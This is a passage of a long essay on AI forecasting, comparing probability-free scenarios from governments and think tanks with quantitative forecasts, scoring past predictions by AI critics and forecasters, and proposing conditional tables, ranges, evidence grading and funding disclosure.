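The team read earlier scenarios and consulted specialists, then reduced its 25 parameters to nine that it considered fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, and another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would agree to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

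The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. It ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not give AI such priority otherwise. That decision removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is also an unquantified and debatable judgement about probability, since a US commission was already urging Congress to fund a race to AGI in November 2024. The team excluded other combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. It left out the combination of powerful models that anyone can download and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", the Centre for Future Generations explains, but because misuse matters more for policy.

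The remaining combinations fell into about ten storylines, which the team drafted year by year and sent to 20 experts. None came from AI companies, but the group included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, who are known for numerical forecasts and here helped to revise scenarios that have no probabilities. In the first draft, an arms race led to acute conflict. Some experts thought it could settle into a long stand-off instead, so the published version includes both endings.

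*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges its five finished scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. In the other, a research group strips the safeguards from a downloadable model, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments.

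The team considered giving likelihoods but decided that readers would learn more by taking each future seriously. It did publish numbers for compute. Even in Take-off, the largest training run initially grows only 3.5-fold a year, compared with the recent fivefold growth that Bengio and colleagues report. The team expected shortages of power, chips and data to slow growth. It may be right, but as a result none of the five scenarios starts by continuing the recent trend.

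### Government scenarios and technological determinism

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the third, AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) give no probabilities in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, but they say the experts they consulted expected levels of performance that matched the two middle scenarios. Readers can therefore tell roughly which scenarios are more likely, but not by how much.

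The British government's first set of AI scenarios, from 2023, began with five uncertainties. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update separates job losses from adoption and again has five scenarios, from Slow Burn to Take-Off. It excludes likelihoods from its scope, but one of its main findings is that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030.

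The government also asked members of the public about the 2023 scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) says that participants put safety ahead of capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. This was public engagement in Guston's sense, but it was small and hurried, and participants responded to scenarios that experts had already chosen.

University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises an argument by two of the university's scholars, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling. They argue that the future depends on who has power over choices about technology, and that the people who hold that power benefit when technology seems to develop by itself. Smith and Stirling want the public to have more influence, and they recommend that people who study the future reveal the interests behind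 a technology, compare more varied technological paths and let more people take part.

Their criticism applies to the AI scenarios even though these offer several futures. The British scenarios differ first in how fast AI improves and second in social conditions. The Centre for Future Generations considered public backlash but left it out of its nine core parameters because it saw backlash as a cause of other changes. It defined backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. American voters blocked data centres in November 2026 with opposition far below that level. Starting with capability is reasonable because it limits what people can do with AI, but planners who followed Smith and Stirling might start with who owns AI, or with whether countries choose to build large general-purpose models at all.

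### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate research has the longest experience with scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers could not plan with a range of projected warming unless they knew how likely its upper end was. If experts would not estimate the probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would do it for them. Even if every scenario were equally likely, the resulting temperatures would not be, because warming depends on both emissions and how strongly the climate responds, and more combinations of the two can produce middling results than extreme ones.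 Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so scientists cannot estimate their probability as they would for a natural system.

The reception of a later scenario, RCP8.5, supports Schneider's prediction about readers. Its emissions were near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, but many researchers called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that the label was misleading, because the scenario required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it and that it was still useful for studying the period to 2050. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such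 high emissions as low. RCP8.5 remained a sensible way to study extreme warming, provided readers knew that it was not a typical scenario.

Readers of AI scenarios could make similar mistakes. If they treat the British government's five scenarios as equally likely, they give the Take-Off scenario a 20% chance. But the government also sorts the scenarios into three rates of progress, and readers who treat those rates as equally likely give Take-Off a 33% chance.

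### When a safeguard is worth its price

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20. If the loss has probability *p*, the safeguard saves 20*p* on average, so it is worth buying only if

20p > 1, or p > 5%

Knowing that a loss is plausible does not settle whether to buy the safeguard, because the loss's probability may be above or below the 5% threshold. If the loss would follow only from the sharp acceleration in the pilot study, the experts' estimate of 20% and the superforecasters' 8% would both justify the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 10%, and only the experts' estimate would justify it. Buying protection against every plausible loss can cost more than it saves. A hundred safeguards costing 1 each, against separate dangers that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 20, would cost 100 and save only 20 on average.

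Defenders of scenarios reply that nobody knows *p*. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND described deep uncertainty as a situation where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. Derbyshire and colleagues add that a low probability may rest on weak knowledge, in which case it would be unwise to dismiss an extreme danger because of the number alone.

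Lempert and his colleagues developed a method called robust decision-making. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably well in most of them. They consider probabilities only late in the process, when they can ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be better.

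A third option shows how this can help. Suppose the government can pay 0.2 to monitor AI and buy the safeguard only when it sees the danger coming. It then acts late, so it still loses 2. Monitoring therefore costs 0.2 if the danger never comes and 3.2, including the safeguard, if it does.

| Policy | Cost without the danger | Cost with the danger | Cheapest on average if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
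| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | below 1.2% |
| Monitor, then buy | 0.2 | 3.2 | between 1.2% and 27% |
| Buy now | 1 | 1 | above 27% |

Monitoring is the best choice at both 8% and 20%, so the government does not have to decide which forecasters are right. It still has to judge whether the probability is above 1.2%. Monitoring also has to give enough warning, which is doubtful if AI progress accelerates suddenly. If the warning would come too late to help, the 5% threshold applies again. Robust decision-making therefore still needs an estimate of the probability, though a rough one can be enough.

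### Checking scenarios and their effects

A scenario without a probability cannot receive a Brier score, but people can check its dated claims. In Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026, which was a good guess. The scenario also has AI's abilities largely levelled off by late 2026, which was a poor guess, since AI reached 94% on FrontierMath that September. A forecaster who had given the plateau a 70% chance would have scored badly, but the Centre had said only that it was plausible.

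One can also check whether events fall within the range of a set of scenarios, but they almost always will if the range is wide enough. Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios, for example, run from no further progress to AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The Centre for Future Generations' compute projections allow a better test because they could all turn out too low.

Planners often say that scenarios should be judged by whether they improve decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected them in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with industry, much as one of the scenarios had suggested. The case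 study credits the scenario discussions, but the growth of private space companies would have pushed NASA in that direction anyway. The book also reports a study of 24 large Australian companies that had published climate scenarios. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could point to changes in investment or risk management.

Scenarios can influence people without any probabilities, as the Citrini essay may have done when share prices fell in February 2026. They can also spread an imaginary, since the people who write them decide which futures officials will discuss. The British government wants its AI scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for all departments, so anything they leave out may be missing from many plans at once. For the 2023 set, the Government Office for Science left out largely benign futures to give officials problems to solve. A reader who does not know this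 may conclude that the experts consider a good outcome implausible. The office also assumed that the British government would do nothing new about AI before 2030, although it called such inaction "implausible" in the same report. It hoped officials would use the scenarios to find a better future than any of the five.

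## Have the critics of hype foreseen AI well?

Like scenarios without probabilities, most criticism of AI forecasts is hard to score, because critics seldom give dates. But some critics have said what AI would or would not do, and enough had happened by December 2026 to check many of those statements.

### Choosing statements to score

A statement is worth scoring if its author published it before anyone knew the outcome and worded it precisely enough for a stranger to judge. The original wording matters because critics become known for things they never wrote. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history of an early chess program, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus asserted that no program could beat a ten-year-old at chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that one program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, a much weaker claim. He later objected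 in print that he had never said a computer could not play chess.

Statements about capability, timing, economics and politics need separate scores. Someone who doubted that AI would ever prove a famous theorem may still have been right that AI companies would gain too much power.

The critics also come from different fields. MacKenzie works in STS, Emily Bender is a computational linguist, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who argues that neural networks lack abilities that general intelligence requires. If Marcus is wrong about neural networks, that is not evidence against a sociologist's account of how promises attract money.

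Nobody has drawn a random sample of critics' predictions, so the examples below can't show how accurate critics are on average. If 100 critics each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, about five would get at least eight right and about five would get at least eight wrong. A writer could make critics look good or bad at forecasting by citing only one of these groups.

### Claims about what AI can do

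In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that programs still could not play even amateur chess, "and the world championship tournament is only two years away". He was right to doubt Simon's date, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Dreyfus also mocked a 1960 claim that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

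Dreyfus's own forecast did worse. He distinguished four types of intelligent activity and held that progress in two of them would require computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only prototype. He blamed the weakness of chess programs on their lack of "fringe consciousness", a player's background awareness of the whole position, which implies that strong chess would require the new kind of machine. He lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, and Deep Blue, a digital computer, later won largely by searching some 200 million positions a second.

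Image recognition is a more favourable case for Dreyfus. MacKenzie recounts how a neural network called AlexNet won a competition in 2012 with an error rate 40% lower than its best conventional rival's. It learned from labelled pictures instead of following rules that programmers had written, and its design loosely resembles the brain's connected neurons. Dreyfus was right that written rules would not be enough. But AlexNet still ran on a digital computer, using two graphics chips in a student's bedroom.

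The best-known recent critics of AI's abilities are Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Their paper was mainly about the costs and biases of training on huge amounts of web text, and it made no dated predictions about what models would fail to do. Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more testable claim in 2020. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got nonsense, and argued that such problems were beyond any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, a model of this kind that OpenAI described the same year, added two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

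Other writers broadened the claim. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The words "will not" make this a forecast, but nobody could score it unless Harper said what a model without understanding could never do. Kagan-Kans thinks describing AI as autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023 but is not in 2026.

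In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article she finished in January, Bender (2026) calls AI a "parlor trick". She argues that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, so they credit a chatbot with reasoning when it only manipulates the form of words. Her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna was titled *The AI Con*. She concludes in the article that no technology sold as AI lives up to the claims about what AI "is or soon will be".

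On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A proof checker tests only whether each line follows from the rules, so its result doesn't depend on a reader imagining a mind behind fluent prose. The proof therefore refutes the idea that AI's apparent ability at mathematics exists only in the reader's mind, though Bender can still deny that Claude understands the proof.

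Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose just as abruptly. This test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews. Bender's article also describes the systems sold as AI as separate and purpose-built. Chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are, but Astra and Fable are general models that also write software and answer questions.

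Belsunces Gonçalves has not lost his bet against AGI, because AI had not met the LEAP survey's definition by December 2026. But in 2025 he also wrote that there was "no evidence" that AGI could transform industries as its promoters claimed. That claim was already too strong, since he cited researchers on both sides of the question, and it is much harder to defend now.

MacKenzie expected diminishing returns, but his curve relates performance to compute rather than time, so the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not contradict it. The jump does count against one scenario he described in February 2026, in which each new model improves a little on the last but the improvements become "increasingly disappointing". He presented this as a possibility, and he also quoted a researcher who thought superintelligence was very close.

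Marcus has taken more risks. In March 2022 he published an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and ChatGPT appeared that November. He did better in March 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, a price war, no fix for AI's tendency to invent facts, and no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. This was broadly right, although OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived before the year ended. In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning mathematicians' ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof suggests that AI will manage the second task well before the deadline, but cooking may take longer.

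### Money, power and work

Critics have a better record on economics and politics, partly because they often described things that had already begun. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform people, was unproductive and tended to concentrate power in "an engineering elite". Four companies now account for most capital spending on AI, which supports the claim about power.

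However, no developer has moved far ahead of the others. *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but its writers estimated the real lead among American companies at no more than two months in early 2026. Models that anyone can download have also not declined as Aschenbrenner predicted, which *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists as the one clear error among eight of his major predictions. Power has therefore become concentrated among data centre owners more than in any one laboratory.

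It is still unclear whether critics are right that AI is unproductive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". His assessment fits the criticism so far, but businesses may take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity.

Bender's claims about hidden labour are well founded. She describes data workers who label text and images for very low pay, and agencies that now offer translators less money to correct a machine's output. The start-up Mercor, which finds doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025. These observations are about the present, so anyone can investigate them without taking a view on AGI.

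Belsunces Gonçalves relays a broader warning that AI could favour capital over labour. American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. The fall is consistent with the warning, but the share was declining slowly long before ChatGPT, and nobody has shown how much of the latest fall is due to AI.

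Doubts about revenue have held up poorly. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the $18 billion projected in *AI 2027*, and forecasters in a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse had underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Rising revenue does not refute Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI lacked a clear path to profitability, because a company can sell more each year and still lose money. Altman's promise of hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by 2030 cannot be proved wrong for another three years.

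Warnings of a bubble are harder to score, because a critic who warns of a crash every year will eventually be right. MacKenzie wrote that there was clearly a risk of wasting trillions of dollars and that some quite small event might puncture the market. AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026, but he had given no date for a collapse and had not said how large a fall would count as one, so the fall doesn't show whether he was right.

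The clearest success was predicting local resistance, and the most checkable forecast of it came from an investor, Nathan Benaich. His annual State of AI Report predicted a backlash against American data centres that would also affect the 2026 elections. The report later graded this as partly right, because opposition had become a campaign issue but the forecast had also required an effect on the results. Jedlička, who complained about scenarios without effective opposition, also expected protests and new laws. Voters' rejection of data centres that November fits his account, although he had not said where or when it would happen.

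### Forecasters by the same rules

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a mostly new group the same questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared both sets of answers with what had happened by 2023. The first survey looked very accurate. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and six came later or had not arrived by the forecast date. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range, because AI had still not done it.

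The forecasts in the second survey were badly wrong. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the experts answered. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

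| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

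The last row updates Alexander's comparison to include the Riemann proof. The first group's forecasts for mathematics were at least 40 years too late, and the second group's at least 11.

Alexander suspects that many experts chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard or easy task, whatever the current date was. In the six years between the surveys, the median forecast moved three years later. The 2016 answers also depended on wording. Experts gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked about the automation of every occupation. These results are strong evidence for critics who say that expert surveys make guesses look like knowledge.

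People who practise forecasting did somewhat better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on the AI questions.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows errors in the other direction. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Most of their descriptive predictions held up. For example, AI agents that book travel or order food struggled to find users, while agents that write code spread quickly.

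The 65% depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so the two graded each category and then combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The two were also grading their own predictions. One reader objected that they had estimated the leading company's lead without naming the company.

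At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the group had raised its estimate of the pace, and its November forecast again put superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has an interest in its reputation, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with foreseeing the rise of coding agents in early 2026. His earlier Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* said that a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021 read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years. That scenario's success is one reason people paid attention to *AI 2027*, so Kokotajlo, like Bender among the critics, is not a randomly chosen example.

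Benaich's State of AI Report provides a longer record. It graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A success rate of 48% is more impressive the more surprising the predicted events were, but readers cannot easily judge that because the forecasts did not include probabilities.

Several of the executives' predictions have not come true on time. In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In March 2026 ordinary people could still solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, while the best models solved almost none. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry. Both men were wrong about timing, but Amodei was off by much less than the experts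 who predicted that AI would reach top-level mathematics in 2066.

Many critics and most of the surveyed experts therefore underestimated how capable AI would become and how soon. The AI Futures Project and some executives overestimated its progress, usually predicting advances months or a few years too early.

### Critique without prediction

Many STS scholars would reject this exercise, because they study the effects a promise has when someone makes it. Whether investors acted on a promise in 2024 doesn't depend on whether it later came true. A promise made without good evidence is also hype even if it comes true, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute a critic of AI hype, just as a winning ticket doesn't refute someone who called the lottery a bad investment.

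This defence is sound for any conclusion that would hold even if the forecast changed. Van Lente's account of how promises become obligations would still hold, and so would Fisher and Severini's recommendation that debates about AI should draw on more kinds of expertise, since historians could be useful whether AGI is five years away or fifty. But the skeptics Fisher and Severini describe are making a prediction when they share a disbelief that AI "can or will live up to" its high expectations.

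Other conclusions depend on a forecast that the critic has not stated. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) calls it unfounded to claim that AGI is close. Read literally, this is a judgement about the evidence in 2024, but a government that ignored AGI because of it would be right to do so only if AGI were a long way off. Bender's phrase "or soon will be" is explicitly about the future. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as infeasible and fears of extinction as a distraction, and the second claim relies heavily on the first.

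Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, who can examine either biased hiring software or the risk that developers lose control of an advanced AI system. The second task is a distraction if the chance of losing control within ten years is one in a million, but few people would call it one if the chance is one in ten. Critics who call the risk a distraction have therefore judged it to be unlikely. They are entitled to that judgement, but they should give readers the same reasons and rough numbers that they ask of forecasters. A critic who gives no number also has an unfair advantage, because nobody can calculate how far the critic's predictions were from the actual pace of progress.

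### Sceptics who expect fast progress

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, show that someone can criticise technological determinism, which they define as the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to transforming society, without predicting that AI will fall short. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and also to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that its capability alone determines its effects. Kapoor and colleagues also reject the opposite view, which treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and expects technology to fit around them.

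Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe, a question missed by determinists, who ignore the trials, and by defenders of the status quo, who only point them out.

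This is more a development of an earlier argument than a retreat from it. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word never meant unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor were objecting to the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They now say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they intend to measure it.

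Kapoor and colleagues also make a forecast that could be proved wrong. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks such as original research. The Riemann proof, which came ten days after their article, fits what they say about the first kind of task, since few results are easier to check than a proof in Lean. On open-ended tasks, they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress is some evidence against this, although AI can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. Kapoor and colleagues give no date by which the chasm should have widened or closed, but they plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that would be evidence against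 the forecast.

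## What quantitative forecasters could do differently

Forecasters could answer much of the criticism without giving up numbers. In a 2023 essay against deterministic thinking, the technology scholar danah boyd argued that people who are certain AI will save the world make the same mistake as people who are certain it will destroy it. Both groups fix on one future, stop noticing how else things could go and come to distrust anyone who disagrees. Instead, boyd recommended thinking in probabilities, because a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, depending on the society that adopts it. A forecast that gives only one date omits both the other possible futures and the effect of society on which are likely.

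### Splitting a headline into conditions

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030. Critics complain that such a figure leaves out the decisions it depends on. To show those decisions, the forecaster can list possible budgets and policies, estimate how likely each combination is, and give the chance of AGI under each. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of AGI by 2030 in this case | Contribution |
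|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows, no limit | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Spending stalls, no limit | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Spending grows, limit | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Spending stalls, limit | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

"Spending grows" means that the compute in the largest training run at least triples each year to 2029. "Limit" means that the United States and China enforce a cap on training runs before 2029. The headline figure is the average of the four chances of AGI, weighted by how likely each case is:

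0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5

The table also implies a 61% chance of AGI without a limit and a 23% chance with one. Readers who disagree about the politics can change the second column and keep the third.

Conditional forecasts don't measure cause and effect, so a legislator who concludes from the table that a limit lowers the chance of AGI by 38 percentage points could be wrong. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecast of a bad economy if that party wins would be correct even if the party does no harm. Similarly, governments might agree to a limit only after a frightening breakthrough. AGI would then already be close in the cases with a limit, and the table would understate how much the limit lowers the chance of AGI.

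One remedy is to add the breakthrough as another condition and compare cases that differ only in the limit. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for AI forecasters. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago, the AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the institute now uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

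The AI Futures Project already publishes something like the first row, since it assumes that nobody slows development. Prediction markets seldom offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition fails. Forecasters face a similar problem, because only one row of the table will come true and nobody can score the other three.

### A range instead of a year

Readers are likely to misinterpret a forecast that gives only a year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many readers had taken the title as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive that year. When the group's dates moved later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the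 new estimate for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, with 2027, though it also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. The forecasters were more to blame for this confusion than journalists, because they had named their scenario after the year.

Forecasters can lead with a range, though this gets them less attention. The LEAP survey, for example, reports the dates by which experts see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an event. The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as "fan charts", with shaded bands for different probabilities, in 1996. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to drop the charts because they conveyed little useful information and attracted little public attention. A plain sentence such as "we think AGI is as likely to come after 2034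 as before it" may work better.

### Grading the evidence behind a number

A range shows how unsure forecasters are, but gives no idea of how good their evidence is. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, which attaches five things to a quantity:

- Numeral: the figure itself.
- Unit: what it measures.
- Spread: the range of error.
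- Assessment: an overall judgement of its reliability.
- Pedigree: a rating of how people produced it, often from 0 to 4 on criteria such as data and validation.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder used a doubling time of five months and a required coding uplift of 20. The evidence for the doubling time is stronger, though the two numbers look equally solid in the calculation. People can estimate the doubling time from surveys and past models, so it might earn a pedigree score of 2. Nobody has ever seen an automated coder, so the required uplift might earn 0 or 1. But the required uplift matters less here. Doubling it to 40 delays the automated coder by about five months, while increasing the doubling time to ten months delays it by 21. Forecasters should worry most about numbers that have weak evidence and a large effect on the date.

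The statistician Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues, including Funtowicz, extended this approach in 2013 with "sensitivity auditing". Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much the answer changes. An auditor also asks why somebody built the model, whether its mathematics serves mainly to impress, which assumptions its builders never stated, and whether they understated the uncertainty in their inputs to get a precise result. One rule is that choosing the right question to model matters more than doing the calculation correctly. An auditor of a timeline model might ask why it predicts when AGI will arrive rather than when regulators will be able to test it. An auditor would probably also have noticed that the AI Futures Project's materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for political slowdowns, when some had not.

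The Dutch environmental assessment agency used NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty, after one of its own statisticians publicly accused it in 1999 of relying too heavily on models. NUSAP is slow to apply, and its pedigree scores are opinions. Hostile auditors could also use it to discredit any model they disliked, since every model has weak assumptions.

### Assumptions from other fields

Auditors who share the forecasters' background will miss the same things. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo adds that these nontechnical fields increasingly determine how AI will go.

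Forecasters could divide the work of filling in the conditional table. Engineers could estimate the chance of AGI in each case, while political scientists, financiers and electricity grid planners estimate how likely each case is. For example, someone who has fought a planning dispute may know more about the future of data centres than someone who trains models.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consulted widely for *AI 2027*. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also took comments from over 100 people, but many of these were specialists in AI or its governance. The Centre for Future Generations likewise chose outside advisers who had expertise in advanced AI. Recruiting people from beyond the field takes time and money, and some will reject the whole premise. Outsiders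 can also be wrong, so forecasters should record and score their estimates too.

### Who pays

Critics have some reason to suspect that money shapes AI forecasts. Epoch AI disclosed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known about the funding. A month after Epoch AI released its economic model, GATE, two of the people who had built it announced Mechanize, an automation start-up. Neither fact shows that anyone altered a result, but readers would want to know both.

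A disclosure should list funders, shares, paid advice and any plans to start a company or fund in the field. Medical journals have required such statements for decades. Forecasters would lose some privacy, and readers may dismiss sound work because of who paid for it.

Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough. So readers still need a way to check the forecast itself.

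### Central banks and epidemic models

Central bankers have long known that their forecasts move the economy. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that interest rates would probably stay exceptionally low at least until mid-2013. Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago pointed out in 2012 that people can understand such guidance in two ways. "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast that the economy will be weak and rates will therefore be low. "Odyssean" guidance is a promise to keep rates low, named after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast. Companies may cut their investment if they hear a gloomy forecast, but increase it if they hear a promise of cheap loans.

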